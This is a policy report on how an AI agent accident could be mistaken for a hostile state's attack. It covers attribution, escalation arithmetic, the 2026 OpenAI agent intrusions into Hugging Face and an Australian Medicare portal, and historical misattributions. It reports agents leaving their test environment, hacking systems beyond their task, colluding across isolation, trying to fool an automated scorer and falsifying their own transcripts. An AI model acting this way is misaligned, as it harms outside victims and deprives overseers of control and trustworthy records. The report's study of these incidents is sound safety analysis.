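# Mistaking an AI accident for an attack by a hostile state: how escalation could follow and what could prevent it

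## How an accident could be taken for an attack

An AI accident is harm that an AI system causes without anyone intending it. The term covers both malfunctions and cases in which an AI agent pursues its assigned task by means its developer never authorised. An agent is a system that carries out many steps by itself, using software tools and often an internet connection. The harm can fall on outsiders who don't know that an AI system is involved. When they see a network go down or files leaving it, they look for someone with a motive. If the victim matters to its government and that government already has an adversary, the adversary is an obvious suspect. A government that blames the wrong suspect may impose sanctions, strike back or call on its allies before anyone knows the cause.

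Software accidents looked like attacks long before AI agents existed. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program that he meant only to gauge the size of the early internet. A bug made it spread so fast that it stalled some 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. Three hours later a scientist at Berkeley posted the warning "We are currently under attack." The programmers who analyzed the worm that night found code that erased its own tracks and imitated ordinary scripts, which suggested a malicious author. A Cornell commission later concluded that Morris had probably not intended the disruption, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). Morris was in the United States and his motive was easy to understand, so the episode led to a new emergency response team and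 not to a diplomatic crisis.

### From a failure to a reprisal

Four steps separate a failure from a reprisal. First, somebody notices an effect. Next, somebody judges whether it was a breakdown or a hostile act. If it looks hostile, investigators attribute it, which means they decide who is responsible. The government then decides whether to respond.

How officials classify an unexplained failure can determine much of the response. Once they treat it as a probable hostile act, security agencies take charge, officials begin to consider retaliation, and the investigation focuses on who did it, which makes it harder to conclude that the failure was an accident.

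Engineers who ask only what broke can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real attack as an accident. The Stuxnet worm, reportedly the work of the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant for more than a year before European security researchers found it. During that time, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetence or sabotage by their own people. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, a game-theoretic study of retaliation, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) call this kind of mistake a detection failure. A government that never suspected an attack would avoid false accusations but would have many detection failures.

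### What the victim of an agent can see

An AI agent leaves much the same traces as a human intruder because it works through the same accounts, networks and programming interfaces. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Owns This Agent?* that tracing an agent is difficult because the evidence is split between the victim and the company that hosts the underlying language model. The victim has the source addresses, the accounts the intruder used and a record of what it did, but cannot see the company's logs, which tie every call to the model to a customer account. The company, in turn, cannot see what its customer's agent did in the outside world. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the source became clear only after the two firms connected their separate investigations.

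Some of the accidents that Chocron and colleagues describe would be very hard for the people affected to distinguish from malice. A badly configured price-monitoring agent sends so many requests that it overwhelms another firm's service, and to that firm the traffic looks like sabotage. A browsing agent reads an instruction that somebody has planted on a web page and starts copying data out, which looks like theft to the data's owner. The person who deployed the agent didn't want the result in either case.

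Chocron and colleagues concede that human attackers create the same gap and that ordinary investigation can close it, one case at a time. Such investigation takes time, though, and requires several organisations to cooperate. These demands are a nuisance in a fraud case, but they may be the main problem in a confrontation between two armed states.

Automation also reduces the evidence of who was behind an operation. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that the less a human operator does, the fewer clues tie that person to the operation. If Russians and Chinese use the same AI to write an attack script, the script gives little indication of which of them was responsible. He expects motive, the location and ownership of the machines, and leaders' communications to still provide clues even after a fully automated attack. AI may also help defenders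 sift this evidence faster. But these clues were developed to identify deliberate attackers, and they can mislead analysts when the event was an accident. An accident has no motive, but analysts in a crisis can usually think of one. The machines may really be in the rival's territory. Intercepted messages between leaders will contain no order to attack, but that would also be true if the leaders had kept an order secret.

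### Three ways to blame the wrong author

Attribution can be technical, political or legal. Technical attribution identifies the machines and people behind an incident. Political attribution is a government's decision to name another government. Legal attribution establishes whose act the incident was under international law, which treats the conduct of a state's own organs as the state's conduct. A private AI company is not ordinarily such an organ. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes splitting the inquiry further, into whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, and treating a finding on one as no proof of the others. It cites the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a restatement by experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, which says that even the fact that an operation originated from a state's government computers is "usually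 insufficient evidence" for attributing it to that state.

A country can blame a foreign state for a failure of its own AI system. The mistake is to classify the failure as an attack, which happens before anyone should be asking who was responsible, and the way to correct it is a domestic engineering inquiry. Baliga and colleagues would call this a false alarm. Their example is from 2018, when the Democratic National Committee in the United States told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to get into its voter database. The intruders were testers whom the party's Michigan branch had hired to imitate Russians.

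A country can also read a foreign company's accident as a deliberate act by the company's government. This mistake may be harder to catch, because the technical finding can be correct. The traffic did come from that country, and the system did belong to a firm with close ties to the state. Better tracing only makes the accuser more confident, and the victim cannot tell from its own logs what the government knew or wanted. The model in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* does not easily cover such a case, since all its attackers choose to attack.

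A third party could also have staged the incident. Lohn notes that an operator could direct an AI to imitate another group's style, so that investigators find the habits they expect from that group. Baliga and colleagues find that the states most likely to be impersonated are those that already attack often and those whose attacks are easy to detect and attribute. The impostor may only want to hide, or it may want to start a war between the victim and the state it impersonates, which strategists call a catalytic war.

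### Weighing the suspects

Investigators usually have evidence that fits some explanations better than others, but rarely proof, so their conclusions also depend on what they believed beforehand. An example with invented numbers shows how much.

Suppose a port's control network fails during a dispute with a rival state. The intruder worked without pause, took nothing that could be sold and made little effort to hide. Analysts put the probability of this pattern at 0.3 if the rival attacked, 0.05 if criminals did, and 0.6 if an AI agent went astray. To apply Bayes' rule, they multiply each prior by the matching probability, then divide each product by the sum of all three. With priors of 70% for the rival, 20% for criminals and 10% for an AI agent, the products are 0.21, 0.01 and 0.06, totalling 0.28. The probability that the rival attacked is therefore 0.21/0.28, or 75%.

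| Explanation (illustrative figures) | Probability of the evidence | Tense period: before | Tense period: after | Calmer period: before | Calmer period: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile state | 0.30 | 70% | 75% | 50% | 44% |
| Criminals | 0.05 | 20% | 4% | 20% | 3% |
| AI accident | 0.60 | 10% | 21% | 30% | 53% |

The evidence is the same in both periods, and it fits an accident twice as well as it fits a state attack. In the tense period, the analysts still become more convinced that the rival did it, because the evidence mostly rules out criminals. The criminal explanation loses 16 percentage points of probability, of which about 11 go to an accident and 5 to the rival, which started far ahead. In the calmer period, an accident becomes the leading explanation.

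The result is worse if nobody considers an AI accident. Removing that row while keeping the tense priors in proportion raises the rival's share of the probability to 95%. The analysts have made no error with the evidence they have, but they have omitted a possible cause, as people tend to do with kinds of events they have seldom encountered.

In Baliga and colleagues' model, the defender's suspicions depend on whom it expects to attack. Whenever one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every alarm and suspects the others less, so the others can attack with less risk of being blamed. A state with a reputation for attacks will also draw suspicion away from an accident.

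### How sure a government should be

A probability does not yet say what to do. Let *p* be the probability that the suspected state is guilty, *B* the benefit of punishing it if it is, and *C* the cost of punishing it if it is not. Retaliation then yields *B* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*. Taking restraint as zero, a government gains on average from retaliating only if

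*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* > 0, which rearranges to *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

If striking an innocent state does four times as much harm as striking a guilty one does good, so that *C* = 4*B*, a strike is justified only when the probability of guilt is above 80%. The tense analysts put that probability at 75%, so they should not strike, but their colleagues who forgot about AI accidents put it at 95% and would.

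Baliga and colleagues reach the same rule in different notation. Their defender gains *y* from punishing a guilty attacker and *y* − 1 from punishing an innocent one, so it retaliates only when the probability of guilt is at least 1 − *y*. The two formulas agree when *B* = *y* and *C* = 1 − *y*.

The inputs to this formula are hard to estimate. *p* must be the probability that the government intended the act, which can be low even when investigators are 99% certain which country the traffic came from. *B* and *C* are guesses that shift with the politics. A leader who fears looking weak will put a high value on retaliating, and if *B* rises until it equals *C*, the threshold for retaliating drops to 50%. *Accidents and Escalation in a Cyber Age* (Szarejko and Arquilla, 2021) argues that accidents are most likely to lead to war when states fear reacting too little more than reacting too much.

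The rule also leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose that the tense analysts hold off for a few days and an AI company reports unusual activity in its logs, a clue five times as likely after an accident as after either kind of attack. The probability that the rival attacked falls from 75% to 40%, and an accident becomes the most likely explanation at 58%. But Baliga and colleagues show that pursuing too much certainty can weaken deterrence, because attackers learn that an ambiguous attack goes unpunished. They conclude that a defender that can commit in advance may do best to retaliate less after the incidents that are hardest to attribute and more after clear ones.

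### How a misreading could grow into a conflict

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) distinguishes accidental from inadvertent escalation. Escalation is accidental when a state commits an escalatory act it did not intend, for example through a malfunction or a loss of control over its forces. It is inadvertent when a state acts on purpose but does not realise that it has crossed the other side's red line. Both can occur when a victim mistakes an AI accident for an attack. The AI agent's action is accidental, and the victim then deliberately retaliates against a state that sees the retaliation as an unprovoked attack.

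Scholars disagree about whether accidents start wars. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* finds that accidents have raised tensions between countries many times without leading to escalation. Szarejko and Arquilla say that accidents have sometimes started wars, and cite the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that a false warning of a French invasion triggered the Seven Years' War. So far, governments have mostly responded to cyber operations with restraint.

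Szarejko and Arquilla sort the cyber accidents that worry them into human errors and unauthorised acts, technical errors, and deliberate operations with unintended effects. An AI agent that exceeds its instructions does not fit neatly into any of these categories. Their closest case involved a human, Gary McKinnon, a Briton who broke into American military systems in 2001 and 2002 while looking for evidence of UFOs. He kept about 2,000 computers offline for days and left the Pentagon asking who should face retribution. They argue that the consequences could have been dire if this had happened during an international crisis. An honest explanation might not help, because a state may not believe an adversary that says the incident was an accident.

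Lohn also argues that more attacks, from more attackers with less oversight, raise the chance that one of them crosses the line into armed conflict, and that this can hold even if each attack becomes safer. For example, if each of a hundred incidents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of escalating, the chance that at least one escalates is about 10%. If each incident is half as likely to escalate but there are ten times as many, that chance rises to about 39%. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) suggests that AI-enabled hostile activity short of open conflict could turn a minor crisis into a major war without the usual intermediate steps, though this is a conjecture that no case yet supports.

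The most detailed account concerns nuclear weapons. Acton, in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, describes three routes by which a nuclear-armed state could wrongly conclude that somebody was attacking its deterrent:

- Espionage passes for attack. Working out what a piece of malware can do takes time, and even a program that only spies has come in through a hole that a more destructive one could use.
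- Malware strays. An operation against ordinary military networks spreads by accident into nuclear ones, which is all the easier because some communication and early-warning systems serve both kinds of forces.
- A third party's intrusion looks like the adversary's. Several states have reason to probe the same nuclear networks in peacetime, so that the owner of a malware discovery may not know whose it is.

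Acton writes about operations by states and hackers, not AI agents. But an AI agent that accidentally entered a military network could fit all of these descriptions at once, copying files as a spy would, going further than anyone intended, and belonging to neither side of the dispute.

The victim's response depends on what it fears. A state that doubts its weapons would survive a first strike may disperse them, issue threats or, at the extreme, use some before it loses them. Acton calls this crisis instability. The United States has less reason to fear being disarmed, but it might mistake interference with its early-warning system for the start of a nuclear attack, which he calls misinterpreted warning.

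Neither reaction requires a foreign operation. Acton observes that if a nuclear command system fails because of bad design or old components, its operators may be tempted to blame hackers rather than themselves. This kind of false alarm is hard to dispel. People know a missile warning was false when no missile arrives, but a good cyberattack might leave no sign until someone tries to launch. Finding nothing would therefore do little to reassure a worried government.

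Attribution improves the longer investigators work on it, but a government that finds malware in its nuclear systems during a confrontation may have little time and feel obliged to assume that its opponent put it there. Acton leaves open how strong the resulting pressure would be. Leaders who know that their attribution is shaky might moderate their response. Or they might see the intrusion as the first stage of an all-out attempt to disarm them, and decide that they cannot wait for the forensic report.

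## The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026

For about a week in July 2026, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had broken into its production systems but did not know whose agent it was. The company treated the break-in as an attack and reported it to law enforcement. The intruder turned out to be a large group of agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI was using a set of test problems called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack, and had not meant the agents to leave the test environment.

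### From intrusion to explanation

Hugging Face later reconstructed the campaign in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). It recovered about 17,600 actions, an average of about 160 an hour, between 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July and 14:14 on Monday 13 July (quoted in Schneier, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). The agents first set up a base on other people's machines. On Saturday 11 July they entered Hugging Face's own systems through the pipeline that processes datasets uploaded by users. They spent the weekend collecting credentials and moving between internal clusters of servers. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, they ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

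Hugging Face detected the intrusion early in the week of 13 July, when its monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort alerts, linked several suspicious signals. To analyse more than 17,000 log entries, staff first tried commercial AI models, but safety filters blocked much of the work because the logs contained real attack commands. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it could run on its own servers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), analysing the logs with AI took hours rather than the usual days.

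It published that disclosure on Thursday 16 July. By then it had expelled the intruder, brought in outside forensic specialists and contacted law enforcement, but it still did not know who was responsible.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises an earlier chronology that dates this query to 16 July. On Sunday 19 July, OpenAI began an investigation after an alert about activity inside its own network. On Monday, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. The companies realised only then that they were probably investigating the same incident.

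OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' role in the break-in on 21 July. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had acted without malicious intent. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the two companies were still giving materially different accounts of how the agents had got in, and it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

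### What Hugging Face could infer

In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face concluded that an autonomous agent system had run the whole campaign. It described thousands of actions spread across many short-lived computing environments, with a control system that kept moving between public services. It also thought the system was built on a security research framework. Both conclusions were sound, but the second did little to identify the owner, since criminals and intelligence services can use research tools too.

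OpenAI was running the agents on its own models, with safeguards reduced for the test. Hugging Face did not know which model powered them. It suspected either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had broken or a freely available model without restrictions. Both explanations were wrong, and both implied that a person wanted to break in. Hugging Face did not consider that a developer might have lost track of its own experiment, much as some of the analysts in the invented port example did not consider an AI accident.

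Delangue still had human attackers in mind on 20 July. He told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that the company had probably caught the attack before "the initiating humans were put in the loop". This is hard to reconcile with Hugging Face's view, reported in the same article, that no human had initiated or directed the attack. Perhaps the company found no sign of human involvement in the logs but assumed that people were behind the attack anyway.

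Some of the evidence looked like the work of a deliberate attacker. Hugging Face had to separate real damage from what it called decoy activity, and the agents had worked over a weekend, which could easily have looked planned. Other evidence suggested the real explanation. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* that the only customer content the agents reached was a set of ExploitGym solutions stored in five datasets. These would have been an odd thing for a thief to steal, but they were obviously useful to anyone taking the test. Hugging Face's investigators also told OpenAI on 20 July that they had found the name of an OpenAI server, though it is unclear when they found it or what they made of it. The name alone could not have shown who was responsible, because the agents had already worked from other people's machines and OpenAI might have been another victim.

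### Did anyone blame a state?

No public accusation against a state or a criminal group has turned up from the five days between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's admission. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* notes that the company had not publicly attributed the attack. Neither Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) nor SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* names a suspect. A security executive quoted by SC Media compared the intruder to a burglar who never sleeps, but did not guess who was responsible. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, responded to the breach by complaining that safety restrictions put American models at a disadvantage to Chinese ones, according to ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate*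 (2026). This evidence comes from only a handful of news reports, and someone may have made an accusation elsewhere.

The Chinese government and criminal groups were both plausible suspects. Anthropic had earlier said "with high confidence" that the Chinese government was behind a hacking campaign in which Anthropic's Claude model did 80–90% of the work. The Chinese embassy called this "unfounded speculation", according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. The security company Sysdig had reported a fully autonomous ransomware attack earlier in July.

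Several things may explain why nobody seems to have blamed a hostile state. Hugging Face had not published the technical traces that outsiders would have needed to attribute the break-in themselves. The known damage was modest, the victim was a private company, and no government had to decide anything. The true explanation also came quickly. Five days of restraint in these circumstances is somewhat reassuring, but it is weak evidence of what officials would do under pressure.

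### When OpenAI noticed

Citing people familiar with the investigation, Reuters reported in late July (in an article carried by The Standard) that OpenAI did not realise its agent was responsible until after Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July. The sources said OpenAI's staff found clues in internal logs on the weekend of 18–19 July, and the two companies first talked about the hack on or around 20 July. One source said Hugging Face had already called the FBI by then. OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" but did not answer when Reuters asked what they were. The FBI declined to comment.

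OpenAI's technical report, published a month later, largely fits this account. It puts the decisive alert on 19 July and the link to Hugging Face on 20 July. The query of 17 July is new but does not contradict Reuters, because OpenAI was asking about its own data, not admitting to anything.

The larger difference concerns what came before. OpenAI acknowledges a series of earlier warnings:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent reaching the internet without permission.
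- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. The staff on duty traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that the test could go on.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the agents entered Hugging Face.

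OpenAI had known for weeks that its agents were misbehaving, but it didn't learn that they had broken into another company until nine days after the intrusion began. When OpenAI "noticed" therefore depends on whether the word refers to the misbehavior or the break-in.

No independent party has confirmed the full chronology. OpenAI invited staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, say that OpenAI's own investigation was outside the scope of their work and that they did not see its report before publication. Readers have to rely on the company and on Reuters' unnamed sources for what OpenAI's staff knew and when.

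### What the agents were after

The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

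OpenAI first said the agents were looking for the test answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had received problems that were impossible to solve, which the test's designers had not intended. The differing explanations show how uncertain a motive can remain even when investigators can read the intruder's reasoning, which a victim normally cannot do.

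The transcripts also show that agents joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their assigned task, so the word "accident" needs qualifying. This report uses it because nobody at OpenAI intended the attack, but a suspicious government could reject the distinction between what OpenAI intended and what its agents did.

There is also reason to doubt the company's records. The agents looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read them. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. They could still reconstruct the main events, though they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from their report. The investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except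 where they note it. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. These terms are reasonable for a voluntary inquiry, but a hostile government would probably reject them all.

### The Medicare portal

The break-in at Hugging Face led OpenAI to search its records for others. One had taken place three weeks earlier in Australia. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the national health insurance system, Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data.

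OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It told nobody in Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. The agency did not notice the message for almost 36 hours. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* recounts the rest, using almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released on 23 November at a senator's request.

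Services Australia's security staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September and rated its impact low. That evening they informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. The offices of the prime minister and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach on 19 September, nine days after OpenAI's email, as did the AI Safety Institute, a government body founded that year. When a minister's aide asked whether the institute was involved, the agency's security chief replied that the first priority had been to verify and contain the breach. He also planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent, because the minister's staff feared the company might announce the breach first.

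OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the intrusion and four more to tell the victim. The news took over a week to reach the top of the Australian government. The breach was public by 24 September, when Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reported it. The table lists it with the other intrusions by OpenAI's agents that have reasonably firm dates.

| System entered | When the agents acted | When OpenAI found out | When the victim heard |
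|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts of Hugging Face users | 26 May | An internal team saw unauthorised internet access at about that time | OpenAI described the episode publicly on 26 August |
| Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Hugging Face's production systems | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July, though Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion itself |
| Four accounts on four public services | During the July campaign | By 28 July | On 28 July OpenAI said that it would notify the services' owners |

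OpenAI has found no evidence linking the May episode to the July break-in. By mid-September it had disclosed six more incidents outside Australia. A ministerial aide, citing news reports, wrote that the company was promising to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within twelve if they needed a minor investigation.

### The hearing in Sydney

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), Kwon described the breaches as accidental and "not super sophisticated". He said that OpenAI had learnt to inform those affected even when its information was incomplete. The company now promises to notify them immediately and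 is reviewing tests of its agents going back to November 2025. Kwon also said that OpenAI would support a legal duty to report such breaches. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) quotes the company as admitting that its initial responses "fell short".

Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, had already said he was disappointed by the delay. His government set up a task force and is considering further regulation, with AI safety legislation planned for 2027. Australia treated the intrusion as a company's failure, although a foreign system had entered a government network without permission. The response in the United States was similar. *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (Otto, 2026) reports that fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more information about the Hugging Face break-in, and that Alabama's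 issued a subpoena. Officials in both countries already knew whose agents were involved when they chose their response, and Australia is also an American ally.

### The same intrusion during a crisis

None of the intrusions described above struck a military network or a power grid during a confrontation, so any account of what would have happened in that case rests on reasoning rather than evidence.

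Suppose the agents had entered the control network of a power company on 11 July, in a country that was in a tense dispute with the United States. The next day, that country's government asks Washington whether an American operation is under way, and American officials truthfully say no. They ask OpenAI, which is unaware of its agents' actions and mistakenly denies involvement. When OpenAI corrects this on 20 July, the accusing government could easily dismiss the correction as a cover story prepared in the meantime. In the Medicare case, the mistaken denial could have stood for almost two months. A precise question, with times and addresses, might have led OpenAI to search its logs sooner, but a government under attack may not want to reveal how much it can see.

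Secrecy could also have prevented the match that solved the Hugging Face case. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace some credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced them. A military command might have refused to tell a foreign company which of its passwords an intruder had stolen, or even that there had been an intruder.

The agents' behaviour would also have looked different at a power company during a crisis. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's reconstruction, was struck by their caution. He told Forlini that whenever an agent sent a potentially destructive command to a cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the result. At Hugging Face this suggested that the agent was not trying to break anything. Engineers at a power company who found an intruder simulating destructive commands might have concluded that it was rehearsing an attack.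 The stolen files would also have contained no test answers to suggest a more innocent explanation.

A full explanation would also have come late, since OpenAI did not publish its technical report until 26 August. OpenAI's proof would have consisted largely of its own records. A rival government would want its own experts to examine them and would need a way to arrange this with Washington, perhaps through something like the US–China AI incident channel.

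This scenario seems less likely than the Hugging Face case. The agents broke into Hugging Face because they had inferred that it might hold material relevant to their test, which a power grid would not. Operators can also keep critical control systems off the public internet. But the Medicare case shows that an ordinary research task can lead an agent into a government system, and a task about energy or defence could lead somewhere more sensitive. Intelligence agencies would have had sources that Hugging Face lacked, and might have traced the agents to OpenAI within days. That would probably have reassured an American victim, but not a rival of the United States.

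## The USS Maine, the Gulf of Tonkin and the nuclear false alarms

Unlike the break-in at Hugging Face, some older cases forced a government to decide whether to strike back. The United States used force after the battleship Maine exploded in 1898 and after a reported naval attack in the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964, both times on evidence that later investigators rejected. In four false nuclear alarms between 1979 and 1995, American, Soviet or Russian officers noticed the error in time.

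### The Maine

The USS Maine blew up in Havana harbour at 9:40 p.m. on 15 February 1898. Cuba was a Spanish colony in revolt, and President William McKinley had sent the ship to protect American interests and put pressure on Spain. The explosion killed 266 of the 354 crew, according to *How the Battleship Maine Was Destroyed* (Rickover, 1976), a history by an American admiral who reopened the case. The captain, Charles Sigsbee, assumed at once that he was under attack, and his first order on reaching the deck was to post sentries against boarders.

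A naval court of inquiry investigated for a month. Divers had found the keel bent into an upside-down V, about 30 feet above its normal position. Witnesses described two explosions, the first of which seemed to lift the front of the ship. The court decided that only a mine under the hull could have bent the keel that way, and that the mine had set off ammunition in the forward magazines. The U.S. Navy's *Report of the Naval Court of Inquiry* cleared the crew of negligence, but the court could not find out who had laid the mine.

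The inquiry had serious weaknesses. The divers worked in muddy water, and the court called no outside technical experts. It did not hear George Melville, the Navy's chief of steam engineering, who thought that a magazine had exploded by accident. Sigsbee, who would have shared the blame for an accident, attended some sessions and questioned witnesses. A Spanish inquiry had noted that nobody had seen a column of water or dead fish, the usual signs of an underwater explosion, or found wires for firing a mine. Rickover doubts that the court would have blamed a mine if the ship had blown up in the same way in an American or friendly port. If he is right, the court blamed a mine largely because it suspected Spain, although it cited the bent keel as evidence.

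In 1911 Army engineers built a dam around the wreck and pumped out the water so that a second naval board could inspect the hull. The board rejected the first court's main evidence, the bent keel, because the exploding magazines could have bent it by themselves. It still blamed a mine, but placed it about 45 feet further back, where some of the bottom plating had folded inward. Rickover speculates that the board was willing to correct the court's engineering but not to ask whether the country had gone to war over a mistake.

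In the 1970s Rickover had two specialists in explosions, Ib Hansen and Robert Price, re-examine the photographs from 1911. They saw none of the tearing that a mine would have left on the folded plating, and argued that the magazine explosion or the inrush of water could have folded it. They thought the most likely cause was a coal fire that started by itself in a bunker beside a magazine, which nobody had inspected for nearly 12 hours.

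The coal fire remains a hypothesis. Fahey (2023), in *Why did the USS Maine explode?*, calls the evidence for an accident inside the ship overwhelming, but accepts that nobody will know for certain what set off the magazine. Cox (2018), in *Remember the Maine! To Hell with Spain!*, also favours an internal explosion, with more reservations. Both naval boards included men with direct experience of coal fires, and both ruled one out. Later analysis suggests that the Maine's coal was less prone to ignite spontaneously than its type would suggest. Some later studies have produced evidence for an external blast.

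Historians also disagree about how much the explosion contributed to the war. President McKinley did not accuse Spain of laying a mine. On 11 April, in *President William McKinley's Message to Congress on Cuba*, he acknowledged that the court had not assigned responsibility, but argued that the loss of the ship, "by whatever exterior cause", proved that conditions in Cuba were intolerable. On this argument, Spain was at fault for failing to keep a visiting ship safe, so McKinley did not need to establish who had attacked it. He did need the explosion to have been an attack, and the court was probably wrong to conclude that it was.

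The joint resolution that Congress passed that month, reproduced by The American Presidency Project, also listed the ship's destruction among its grievances. But the United States had been pressing Spain since the previous year to end the fighting. According to Teaching American History's *The Spanish-American War*, most historians think the sinking played some role in the war, but few call it decisive. *Maine, U.S.S., Sinking of the* describes the two countries as already heading for conflict over Cuba. Fahey, however, thinks the explosion probably made war inevitable, especially once the court had blamed a mine. Rickover sees a slim chance that a finding of "accident" or "cause unknown" would have prevented war. Congress declared war 35 days after the court reported. The mistake probably hastened a war that had other causes.

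### The reported attack of 4 August 1964

On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer Maddox in the Gulf of Tonkin. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008) treats this attack as beyond doubt. Two nights later, the Maddox and a second destroyer, the Turner Joy, reported another attack, which probably never happened. Their crews relied largely on radar and sonar contacts in the dark. Within hours, the commander on the scene, Captain John Herrick, warned that many of the contacts looked doubtful. He suspected freak weather and overeager sonar operators, and suggested a complete evaluation before any further action. In a later message he still vouched for the original ambush that night, so Washington did not receive a full retraction.

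Officials in Washington looked for confirmation and thought they had found it in North Vietnamese messages intercepted by the National Security Agency (NSA). Decades later, NSA historian Hanyok re-examined the intercepts in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* and concluded that nobody had attacked the destroyers on 4 August. Messages that officials had read as evidence of a new attack were about the aftermath of the first one, including the recovery of damaged boats. He also concluded that the way the NSA presented its intelligence had kept the Johnson administration from seeing the whole story. *Tonkin Gulf Intelligence "Skewed" According to Official History and Intercepts*, published by the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, summarises the charge that analysts made the intelligence "fit the claim" of an attack.

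Louis Giles, the NSA's director of policy, replied in the NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). He found Hanyok's case against a second attack convincing but set out to refute some of Hanyok's other statements. Hanyok answered him in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006). The agency's insiders thus came close to agreeing that there had been no second attack, but they still argued about how the analysts had behaved.

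The United States responded to the supposed attack long before the error was corrected. American aircraft bombed targets in North Vietnam on 5 August, and on 7 August Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which Hanyok describes as the blank cheque that President Lyndon Johnson had wanted for intervention in Southeast Asia. Hanyok's article appeared in a classified journal in 2001, but the NSA did not release it until 2005. According to the National Security Archive, senior officials had resisted its release, reportedly because they feared comparisons with the faulty intelligence behind the invasion of Iraq.

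The Gulf of Tonkin incident shows that a second source can fail to catch an error. Washington had intercepted messages as well as sonar reports, and because the messages were a different kind of evidence, they could have contradicted the sonar. But the analysts already knew what the ships had reported, and this influenced how they read the messages. The real attack on 2 August also made a second attack easy to believe.

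### Four nuclear alarms

The officers who handled the nuclear alarms had minutes to assess them. In the American early-warning system, satellites detect missile launches almost anywhere on Earth and radars pick up the missiles later in flight, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Both send reports to computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States runs jointly with Canada.

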